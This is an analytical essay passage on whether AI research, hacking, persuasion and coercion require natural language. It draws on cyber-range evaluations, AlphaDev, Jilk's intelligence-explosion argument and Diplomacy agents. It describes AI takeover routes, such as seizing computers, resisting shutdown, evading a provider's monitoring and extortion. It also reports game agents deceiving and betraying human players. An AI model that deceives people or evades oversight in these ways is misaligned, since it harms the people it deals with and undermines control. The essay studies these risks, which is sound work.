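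Long chains of steps are a more serious problem. In *Memento*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an open video model to add numbers shown in its first frame. It always added two numbers correctly, but it was right only 7% of the time with five numbers and never with nine. The model generates all the frames of a video together, so it has no finished running total to build on.

Tian and colleagues fixed much of this by having the model make one short video for each step and record its progress in the last frame, which became the first frame of the next video. The model wrote the running total for addition, but for other tasks it drew the current position of a die or the trail of a moving ball. Across six kinds of task, average success rose from 16% to 66% on four-step problems and from 7% to 54% on eight-step problems. Neither change helped much alone. When the model split the video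 without writing down the total, it got no sums of five numbers right.

This suggests that a long chain of reasoning needs a reliable record of earlier results, but that the record doesn't have to be in words. Number words may provide such a record for people, which would explain why Pirahã speakers had the most trouble when they had to remember a quantity. Still, Tian and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and length, and decided what each should record. The method is also unreliable over longer spans. It got sums of five numbers right 93% of the time, and at the same error rate it would get a sum with 100 additions right only about one time in six.

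### Small systems trained only on puzzles

Other systems reason without having learned from text or captioned video. Many of them try the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test how well a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. Most puzzles in the second set, ARC-AGI-2, combine several rules, but at least two members of the public solved every puzzle in the set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the tests.

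The foundation gave its top paper award for 2025 to *Less is More*, in which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau describes a network with about 7 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model. It keeps a draft answer, y, and a scratchpad of numbers, z. Given a puzzle x, it repeats two steps:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times

y ← f(y, z)

The same small network first updates the scratchpad and then uses it to improve the draft. Repeating this loop many times lets it do a long calculation with few weights. After training on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and shuffled copies of them, one version solved 87% of a test set of very hard Sudokus. Another scored about 45% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Each version works on only one type of puzzle, and the ARC-AGI version was trained on the example grids from the test puzzles, as the rules allow.

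AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), uses no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It penalises each candidate program for mistakes and for length. Without the length penalty, a program could just memorise the examples. AlexNot then changes the best candidates, using simple pattern-matchers to suggest which changes to try, and tests them again.

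AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%) for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24.0%, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. These results show that a symbolic code can support some reasoning about unfamiliar problems without natural language. But Case and Danger supplied AlexNot's basic ideas, such as movement and counting, and language models helped them write the code. A variant of AlexNot also rediscovered known equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business, but people had already decided what to measure, which is often the harder part of research.

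### Wordless games

Language models now do far better than either system on these puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. It also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which is a set of games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation designed the games to avoid language and outside knowledge. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97%.

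This change is very recent. In spring 2026, the blogger ddxgz noted in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Two language models released in October 2026, Inception's Mercury 3 Preview and Meta's Muse Spark Open, still scored below 1%, so learning from text isn't enough to do well.

Memory also made a large difference. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning between requests. The notes were mostly in a compact shorthand it had made up, with a turn number, coordinates and a list of moves, much closer to algebra than to English. An agent that learned from text can therefore do some of its planning in its own shorthand, though its hidden reasoning may contain plenty of ordinary language.

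No system without a language model has a comparable score. A small network won a 2025 contest on preview versions of the games with 12.58%. It learned by trial and error which actions changed the screen. The foundation's main results list only models from AI companies. Tycho, an outside entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, scored 100% on the public games, but it also relies on a model that reads text. Case and Danger have so far only sketched how AlexNot might play.

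These results fit the prediction by Lupyan and colleagues but are weak evidence, because the language models are also far larger and cost far more to train. A fair test would compare two networks of the same size and training cost, one trained on language and the other on everything except language. Nobody has run such a test at the scale of the leading models.

### Long plans and abstract subjects

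AlphaZero is the best evidence that planning over many moves doesn't require language, but chess and the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals. Video models lose track after a few steps unless someone sets up a record for them, and the world models that control robots plan over seconds or minutes. None of these systems has carried out a plan lasting months in which people change what they are doing.

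There is even less evidence about law. A video can show two people signing a contract, but not which of them owes the other money or what happens if the payment is late. These facts depend on the words the two people agreed to, so an AI that couldn't read the words would have to infer the agreement from how people behaved afterwards. It might learn that missed payments often lead to visits from bailiffs, but an unusual clause could make its prediction wrong. The studies of aphasia are little help, because the patients had learned about contracts and debts through language before their injuries.

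Money is easier to handle without words because prices and amounts are already numbers. A program can learn to trade from prices alone, with profit as its reward. People can also use money with very little language. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported in 2011 that Nicaraguan homesigners who held jobs and handled cash couldn't reliably match sets of more than three objects. But trading and shopping need only a small part of what people know about money. A trading program whose only input is prices couldn't respond to a new tax until other traders' reactions had changed those prices, and it couldn't negotiate a loan.

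Software is the most promising abstract subject for an AI without natural language, because programs are written in formal languages with exact rules and can be tested by running them. The brain scans also suggest that experienced programmers read code without relying much on the brain's language areas. But those programmers learned from books, teachers and comments in other people's code. In addition, none of the puzzle-solving systems has had to work out what a customer wants a program to do.

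## Whether research, software work and computer intrusion need language

Human programmers learn much of their craft from other people's writing. Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, argued that an AI trying to improve itself would also depend on that writing. He was discussing the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems build successively more intelligent ones until people lose control. An AI might take power without an intelligence explosion, but if Jilk is right, the fastest route to takeover requires language.

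### Jilk's argument

Jilk compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear bomb. A bomb's chain reaction has to sustain itself and get far enough before its own energy blows the material apart. An intelligence explosion would likewise need AI that can build better successors without human help and stop people from interrupting the work.

He argues that both abilities require a "conceptual-linguistic faculty", in which concepts and language work together much as they do in people. In his account, a mind forms rough, overlapping impressions from seeing and acting, and attaches words to some of them. The connection works in both directions, so seeing a bank brings the word "bank" to mind, which may bring up "mortgage", a picture of the monthly statement, and a plan to move money into the right account. He thought no AI of 2017 could do this, because systems built from hand-written symbols had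 no connection to the world, and networks that labelled pictures couldn't go from the word back to the picture.

His argument about building successors has five steps:

1. An intelligence explosion continues only if each AI can improve itself, or build something better, without human help. If it needed help, people could end the process by refusing.
2. Building better AI from today's starting point takes deep knowledge of the physical world, from quantum mechanics to manufacturing.
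3. Outside people's heads, human knowledge exists mainly in words, diagrams, and tools and machines.
4. An AI without the faculty could not use the words and diagrams, and would learn little from the machines.
5. It would therefore have to rediscover a large part of human knowledge before it could build a successor, which would take far too long for an explosion.

Jilk argues that a machine's structure doesn't reveal what it is for or how to use it, even to an AI that could take a chip apart and copy it without using language. He cites Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor while it ran games such as Donkey Kong. Although they could observe every transistor, the methods failed to show how the chip worked.

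Another way to avoid language would be to translate human knowledge into another form, such as a database of equations. Jilk challenges this idea with a thought experiment about the speed of light, which appears in many equations. To use that value, an AI would have to know what light is. Its makers could show it the sun, lightning, fire and reflections, but it would have to generalise from these to cases it had never seen. It would have to recognise the instruments that measure light and imagine how their parts work together. It would also have to interpret explanations of very uneven quality and distinguish physics from poetry about light. Programming in the number wouldn't help, because the AI would then need an explanation of the units, the instruments and everything else the number depends on.

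The example shows that a fact is useless to an AI that doesn't know what the fact refers to. It is less convincing as evidence that an AI needs language, because an agent that had learned from experience how mirrors, lenses and shadows behave would have much of the required knowledge before it read anything. It would need language only to learn what physicists have written.

Jilk estimates that people needed about 100,000 years to come close to building AI. He expects an AI to be faster, but it would still have to learn how objects move and work out how to make tools, refine minerals and eventually produce semiconductors, without knowing in advance that it needed any of these.

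To resist interruption, an AI would have to predict how people might try to stop it, including by deceiving it. Jilk mentions how carefully the Allies hid that they had broken Germany's Enigma code in the Second World War. An AI that knew people only through statistics about their behaviour might fall for a similar trick.

He allows that an AI may not need language to understand the world or act in it, only to use what people already know. His claim also doesn't cover a superintelligence that people build directly, or other dangers such as autonomous weapons. He can't entirely rule out some undiscovered shortcut to the necessary knowledge, though he thinks an AI that took it would know too little about people to stop them from switching it off. Language could also be a "mere instrumental module" that the rest of the system consults, rather than the AI's main way of thinking.

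Jilk's argument is weakest on software. He grants that an AI improving only its own code wouldn't need to know about the physical world, but says it wouldn't be worrying, because it would have no effects outside its computers and couldn't obtain more of them. He thinks that even with internet access, the results would be "incidentally devastating but not existentially threatening". But an AI that had become much more capable through software alone might not have to escape on its own, because its owners would have strong commercial reasons to give it more computers and connect it to the world.

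The argument does not require an AI to start from text. Jilk holds that words get their meaning from seeing and acting, which is closer to LeCun's plans than to how developers train language models. If the argument is correct, an AI must end up with language, however it began.

### Reading from a screen or asking a language model

An agent that starts without text could learn to read from images of text. In 2022, Phillip Rust and colleagues turned English Wikipedia and a large collection of books into images, hid patches of the images, and trained a network called PIXEL to fill them in. It did slightly worse on English than BERT, a comparable language model, but much better on writing systems that neither had trained on.

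FDM-1 has made some progress toward learning language from screen recordings. Standard Intelligence reports that its video encoder can read on-screen text with high fidelity, though transcribing a contract is much easier than understanding it. Screen recordings are also a slow way to collect text. FDM-1's 1.25 trillion transcript tokens are about 4% of the 30 trillion that LeCun assumed for a language model. Still, an agent of this kind could meet Jilk's requirement by learning language from its training data, even if its makers had never trained a language model.

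An agent without language could also have a language model read for it. For example, an agent that designs circuits by simulating thousands of layouts could send a photograph of a component's data sheet to a language model and get back the maximum voltage as a number. This works as long as the designers know in advance what the agent will need to ask. To ask about something they hadn't foreseen, the agent would have to turn a gap in its own knowledge into a request that another system could understand, which is already a large part of using language.

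Jilk's instrumental module covers this arrangement, so it isn't a counterexample to his claim, but it means the agent's core could be anything, even a descendant of AlphaZero. Relying on someone else's language model would make the agent easier to stop, because the company running the model could read its requests and refuse them. Refusals already cause trouble for security testers. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) notes that a language-model agent may complete several steps of a practice attack and then abruptly refuse to continue. An agent with its own copy of a language model would avoid the company's monitoring, but not necessarily the refusals.

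### Finding better algorithms by search

Two DeepMind systems improved basic software without training on anything people had written about it. AlphaTensor, from 2022, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers whose multiplication takes up most of a neural network's computing time. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices, and one that Volker Strassen discovered in 1969 takes 49.

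AlphaTensor treated the search as a game and played it much as AlphaZero plays chess. Its board was a three-dimensional array of numbers, T, that represents the multiplication problem. On each turn it chose three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracted u ⊗ v ⊗ w, the array made by multiplying every combination of one entry from each list. If nothing but zeros remained after R turns, then

T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

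and the moves described a method that needs only R multiplications. AlphaTensor found one with 47 for 4 × 4 grids, although it works only in a restricted arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaDev did something similar for sorting, which underlies everything from search results to social media feeds (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a single-player game in which each move adds one processor instruction to a program, and one wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise correct program. The agent sees the program so far and the contents of the computer's memory after running it. A checker runs the program on test lists and compares the results with the correct order, and the agent's reward depends on correctness and speed.

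AlphaDev cut the best human program for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17, and the one for five numbers from 46 to 42. For four numbers it only matched the human program. One saving came in a part of the standard method that finds the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, so the program only needs to compare A and B. AlphaDev's routine for lists of up to four numbers had 37 instructions instead of 66, although a version tuned for speed ran only about 5% faster than the human one. Programmers added its routines for three, four and five numbers to a standard library for the language C++ that several million people use.

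AlphaDev is good evidence that an AI can improve software without natural language. Its network had the same basic design as a language model, but it learned from processor instructions and their results. However, people decided that sorting was worth improving, wrote the rules of the game and supplied the correct answers. Sorting is also unusually easy to check. AlphaDev had no way to discover that another part of the computer was wasting more time, and making a sorting routine slightly shorter is a far smaller achievement than developing a new generation of AI.

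DeepMind later used a language model for the same kind of search. In AlphaEvolve (2025), Gemini proposes changes to a program, a checker scores them, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It also sped up some of Gemini's training software, which shortened the training by 1%. People still chose the problems, but AlphaEvolve could work on ordinary programs, so they didn't have to design a new game for each problem.

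### AI research and software work

The most direct way for an AI to increase its own abilities would be to do AI research by itself. Human researchers read and write at every stage of that research, but an AI could replace some of the reading and writing with measurement and search.

| Stage | What a researcher reads | What a researcher writes | What an AI without natural language could do instead |
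|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Papers, past results, messages from colleagues | A proposal | Pursue a fixed score |
| Designing the experiment | Descriptions of methods, manuals | A plan and a list of settings | Search over settings |
| Building it | Existing code, comments, error messages | Code | Assemble code by trial, as AlphaDev did |
| Running it | Logs and graphs | Commands, bug reports | Monitor the numbers |
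| Interpreting the results | Tables, samples of the model's output | An analysis | Compare scores |
| Sharing the results | Questions from reviewers | A paper, documentation | Copy weights or measurements directly |
| Getting more computing power | Prices, budgets, company policies | A request to a manager or supplier | Use whatever people provide, or take it |

Researchers have automated parts of AI research without language. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to train one neural network to design others. It tried 12,800 designs, and the best roughly matched the leading human designs on a standard set of small images. The learning rule that Oh's team found by computer search in 2025 goes further, because it improves how agents learn, not just the shape of the network.

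The difficulty is the number of experiments. Zoph and Le could run 12,800 because small networks train quickly on small images. If a leading model takes two months to train, 12,800 runs in sequence would take more than 2,000 years. Developers reduce the computation they need by testing ideas on small models first and by reading about what other people have tried. Suppose a design involves ten decisions with four options each, which makes about a million combinations. If published results rule out two options for each decision, only 1,024 combinations remain. An AI that can't read would have to run experiments to rule out those options itself.

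Language can also be part of what the researchers are studying. To find out whether a change has made a language model better at explaining tax law, a person or an AI has to read the explanations. An AI that worked only on robots or game-playing agents could measure success directly, without having to read such output.

Ordinary software work depends on language because customers usually describe what they want in words. Code itself is less of an obstacle for an AI without language. It contains many English names and comments, but changing every name consistently leaves a program's behaviour the same, so the AI could in principle learn what the code does by running it. At present, only language-model agents have a measured record on long software tasks, and METR has reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for them.

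An AI can therefore improve a piece of software that has a clear score without using natural language, but it needs language to write software to a customer's description. For AI research as a whole, using language takes far fewer resources than any other route. Nobody has shown that an AI couldn't do the research without language, but it would probably fall far behind one that could read.

### Science

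Some of the most powerful scientific models use no natural language. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a chain will fold into. DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. It uses the same training formula as a language model, but its data consists of DNA's four letters instead of words.

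Models of this kind can also design genomes. In 2025, a team at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data to reduce the risk of misuse.

But these models aren't agents. AlphaFold predicts protein structures and Evo continues genetic sequences, and neither has a goal that its output would serve. In the virus project, people chose the aim, selected the designs and ran the laboratory tests.

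A robot chemist at the University of Liverpool is closer to a scientific agent without language. In 2020, it spent eight days mixing chemicals in search of a better catalyst for producing hydrogen from water. A search program with no built-in knowledge of chemistry chose each batch of experiments from the results of earlier ones. After 688 experiments, the robot had found a mixture six times as active as the ones it started with. But people had chosen the ten ingredients and conditions it could vary, and it could not have suggested others.

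An agent without prior knowledge would also lose a lot of time on physical experiments. The robot ran 86 experiments a day, so a million would take it about 32 years. A chemist who has read the literature can skip most of them, and so can a language model. More robots or a good simulator would help, but building either takes knowledge that people have mostly written down.

Scientific prediction and the tuning of a known process therefore don't require natural language. For a research programme that has to choose its own problems, language is again the easiest route. Jilk's argument is strongest here, because without language an AI would have to repeat centuries of work, and physical processes wouldn't run any faster for it. An agent of any kind could use a model like AlphaFold as a tool, but it would still have to know which protein mattered and what to do with the answer.

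### Breaking into computer networks

Official tests of computer intrusion have concentrated on language-model agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and gives a model a goal to reach inside them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

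By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed AISI's hardest range in every finished run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range has stronger defences, and its designers did not plant a way in. They wanted to know whether a model could find one by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

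*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that models given only the objective formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A real intrusion would be harder. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI responded to the attack. The network was small and had no real users, one standard protection was off, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the models did original security research for the price of a cheap flight. They drew on detailed knowledge of operating systems and cryptography, much of it presumably learned from text.

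Agents trained by reinforcement learning have worked almost entirely in much simpler simulators. The agent receives a list of facts, such as which computers it has found and which it controls, and picks a move from a menu. It needs no language because people have already described the network in numbers.

Such agents can fail after a very small change. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on a simulated network of 11 computers, which has about 7.8 × 10¹⁷ possible states. The researchers trained agents on five versions of the network, then tested them on a sixth that differed only in the computers' addresses. Agents that had learned to rely on particular addresses did much worse. Those that used more abstract descriptions of the network coped much better, and some that could keep learning during the test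 partly recovered. Language-model agents had the highest success rate, but they needed more computing power and sometimes got stuck repeating moves or attempting impossible ones.

Moving an agent to a different simulator is harder still, because each simulator describes networks differently. Saika and colleagues wrote rules to translate observations and moves between simulators, so that a policy trained in one could act in another without retraining. The policy won 47.4% of its games in the new simulator, while random moves won 0.2%. They then added a network that made observations from the two simulators look more alike. This narrowed the gap between the policy's scores in the two simulators from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3, but only because its score in the original simulator fell from 99.1% to 60.5%. Its score in the new one also dropped slightly, to 45.2%. But in a third simulator,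 the policy won all 20 of its games with the added network and none without it.

These results are weak evidence about real networks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that defend networks, notes that most studies using such simulators never test the agents anywhere else.

Other automatic systems have had more success with actual programs. In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which seven computer systems found, exploited and repaired flaws in unfamiliar software without human help or language models. But DARPA had simplified the operating system for the contest, and the winner, Mayhem, came last when it later competed against leading human teams. More recently, and on a much smaller scale, FDM-1 found a bug in a mock banking app without a language model.

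An AI can therefore find some flaws in a program without natural language. Using language is the easiest way to break into a whole organisation, though, and nobody has demonstrated another way that works against a well-defended network. An agent that couldn't read might take control of a computer and copy every file without knowing what the files contained or which were important. This would matter less to an AI that only wanted computing power, since it could measure a processor's speed without reading. Keeping control of the computers would be harder, because their owners would discuss the intrusion in emails and phone calls. An AI that couldn't follow those conversations might learn of the owners' plans only when the machines went offline.

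## Whether influencing people and using force need language

An AI that had seized some computers would still have to deal with the people who wanted them back. It could persuade, pay or threaten them, or use machines against them. The board game Diplomacy is the best available experiment on how much influence depends on words, because AI agents have played it against strong human players with and without messages.

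In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Players start with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it. Players can support each other's units and need to do so, although only one player can win.

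Before each turn in Diplomacy, players negotiate privately in pairs, and their promises are not binding. They then write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with ten units has about 140 trillion combinations to choose from. In the silent version, called "no-press" or "gunboat" Diplomacy, players learn about each other's intentions only from the moves.

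### Diplomacy without messages

AlphaZero's method of learning from self-play alone fails in Diplomacy, even when players can't send messages. In chess, a strategy that can't lose to a perfect opponent can't lose to anyone, but when players have to cooperate, copies of the same agent can settle on customs that no person shares. DORA, an earlier agent from Meta, learned silent Diplomacy from self-play alone. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it did well only among copies of itself.

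Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe Meta's solution, an agent called Diplodocus. They first trained a network by behaviour cloning on records of human games. The network gives each possible set of orders, a, a probability τ(a). On each turn, Diplodocus takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for every player and repeatedly revises its estimate of what each player will do. In simplified form, the estimate is

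π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here Q(a) is the average value of those orders against what the other players seem likely to do, and λ sets how closely the estimate follows human habit. If people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more, the formula gives B a probability of 23% when λ is 0.1 and more than 99.9% when λ is 0.01.

Diplodocus models players as varying in λ, with some following habit and others looking harder for the best move. It uses a very low λ to choose its own orders, so it can predict human players without playing like one. It used the same search in its practice games, which taught it the value of positions when the other players behave roughly like people.

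Meta tested two versions of Diplodocus, along with DORA and one other agent, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which power it controlled. Meta paid the players by the hour instead of by result to give them less reason to collude. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. They averaged 27% and 26% of the points in their games, compared with about 14% for an equal share among seven players. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it was at least as good as the experts.

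Diplodocus could also mislead people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of one game from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy research. Playing Italy, Diplodocus moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, which players usually take as an act of war. It then began supporting his units when they didn't need it, which players understand as an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra started to cooperate and left a few places unguarded, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

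An agent can therefore form an alliance and betray it without words. But the trick worked because Diplodocus and Zijlstra shared a convention about what unnecessary support means, and Diplodocus could learn that convention from human games. DORA's poor results suggest that an agent without human games to learn from wouldn't find such conventions by playing against itself.

### Diplomacy with messages

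Meta's Cicero played the full game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combined a planning engine much like Diplodocus's with a language model of 2.7 billion weights, further trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. The planning engine chose Cicero's orders and the orders to seek from the other player. The language model turned these into a message, such as a request for support into Bulgaria. Filters then removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much. Other players' replies changed the engine's predictions, and therefore its plans.

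In 2022, Cicero entered an online league anonymously and played 40 games against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It sent 5,277 messages, and only one player said they suspected it was a bot.

Cicero rarely lied, because its messages had to match its plans. When it planned to attack a player, its filters tended to reject every honest message it could send, so it went quiet. Zijlstra recalled that on the next turn it would often apologise for not seeing the other player's message in time, and that people usually accepted this excuse unless Cicero repeated it to them.

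Later research suggests that Cicero won mainly through tactics. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games against people, and Cicero won 20. The researchers asked the human players to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, to see when a message changed someone's mind. When people suggested a move to another person, they succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero. Players also marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from people, although Cicero broke fewer promises. These players knew they were facing a bot, which probably made them harder to persuade than the people in the league.

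Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play each other 180 times, with three of the seven able to send messages. Copies that could exchange messages about moves finished with only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent each other random old messages, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. This shows that talk adds little between identical planners, which can already predict each other well. None of these studies tested how a silent Cicero would do against six people who were talking to one another about whom to attack.

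General-purpose language models have since become able to play the full game without special training, but talking hasn't always helped them. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 finished with far fewer supply centres when negotiation was allowed than when it wasn't. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues had models play France against six copies of a small language model. OpenAI's o3 did clearly better than Kimi-K2 when nobody could talk, but when talking was allowed, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory.

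The same researchers put Turkey in a position where every other power considered it an enemy, and told the model playing it to change their minds. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The largest shifts came from a fake administrator's message ordering the other player to obey. That weakness is peculiar to language models, and the model tested was small, so the result is weak evidence about people.

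Newer models appear to be better at deceiving in groups. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had them play many rounds of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret team of players must hide who they are while they kill the others. Patel concluded that AIs "are now good enough to run a conspiracy", though they still had trouble with long-term strategy. The game consists almost entirely of talk, so an agent like Diplodocus couldn't play it.

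Much of what makes silent influence possible in Diplomacy comes from the game itself. All the players know the rules, see every move and know that the others want supply centres, so they can recognise a pointless act of support as a signal. They also can't leave the game, call the police or switch off a rival. Outside the game, an AI that wanted a dock worker to leave a gate unlocked on Thursday would have no way to convey that request without language.

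### Persuasion in conversation

Conversational AI can change what people think. In a study published in 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured people's agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation with GPT-4o changed views about 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers combined the most effective training and instructions, the average shift was 15.9 points.

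Most of this effect came from information. Models persuaded best when their replies included many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An agent without language has no obvious substitute for these claims, because a picture or a payment can't convey 20 claims about immigration policy.

Changing a vote is harder. In another 2025 study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before elections in three countries. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

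In all these experiments, people had agreed to talk to a chatbot and then only had to report an opinion. An AI seeking power would need people to act. A small 2024 study by Fred Heiding and colleagues came closer to testing this. They sent 101 people emails containing a link, and 54% of those who received an email written entirely by AI clicked on it. Emails by human experts did equally well, compared with 12% for a control group that received ordinary spam. But clicking a link takes a second, and no experiment has tested whether an AI could persuade a stranger to do months of risky work.

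### Influence without conversation

Some of the most widespread AI influence already happens without conversation. A ranking system determines which videos, posts or search results people see first. A basic one needs only a record of who clicked on what. If people who watched one video tended to watch another, it recommends the second to anyone who has seen the first, without using any information about the content of either.

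Rankings can change opinions under some conditions. In experiments published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed 4,556 undecided voters search results with pages favouring one candidate at the top, which increased support for that candidate by 20% or more. But the voters often knew little about the candidates and had only one source of information. Researchers working with Meta replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election. The users' political attitudes didn't measurably change.

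A system that ranks by clicks also has trouble targeting a particular belief. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content 1,256 users of X saw over ten days, which moved their feelings about the opposing party by about two points out of 100. The researchers used a language model to find the hostile posts. A system without one could learn that certain posts make people stay longer or log off, but it couldn't easily learn which ones make them distrust a court. In every case the influence comes from posts that somebody wrote, so the ranking system relies on other people's language.

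Pictures can influence people when words alone don't. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with the faces of friends who said they had already voted. Turnout in this group was 0.39 percentage points higher than among users who saw no reminder. A reminder without the faces had no effect. But pictures often need words to make clear what they show. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down US share prices, but it spread with a caption, and few people would have recognized the building without it.

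Payments need even fewer words once a market exists. When a ride-hailing app raises the fare in one part of a city, drivers go there. An AI could learn to set such prices from numbers alone. But the drivers already know what the job is, because someone described it to them before they signed up. A bribe tends to be for something unusual and secret, so the person taking it has to find out what it's for.

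Threats are possible without words if the victim can learn the rule by experience, as cattle do with an electric fence. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. If both do, each scores 3, and if neither does, each scores 1. A player who defects against a cooperator scores 5 and the cooperator gets 0. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can enforce a rule such as

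(own score − 1) = 3 × (opponent's score − 1)

by choosing the right probability of cooperating after each possible outcome. The opponent then does best by always cooperating, which earns the extortionist an average of 3.73 per round and the opponent 1.91. As Dharna and colleagues recount, an agent called M-FOS discovered this kind of extortion through reinforcement learning, with no language and no prior knowledge of the strategy.

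People are less willing to give in than the programs M-FOS played against. When Christian Hilbe and colleagues had volunteers play against extortionate programs in 2014, many refused to cooperate fully even though refusing cost them money, and more generous programs earned more than the extortionate ones. The volunteers also had dozens of rounds to learn the rule. A threat to cut off a city's electricity is useful only if people understand what they must do to prevent it before the power goes out, or can work it out after one or two blackouts.

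States often make threats by moving ships or troops, but they also explain those threats in words. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States put a naval blockade around the island, announced its purpose on television and settled the dispute largely through letters and private talks. Language models can already combine words and actions. In the simulated nuclear crisis in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), they could announce one intention and act on another, and they tried both deception and intimidation.

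### Knowing what people believe

To influence people, with or without words, an AI has to predict how they will react, which depends on what they believe. Agents without language can already handle some hidden information. In the board game Stratego, players can't see which enemy piece is which. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), an agent called Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself and used a second network to estimate what the hidden pieces were. It beat a four-time world champion by 15 games to one, with four draws.

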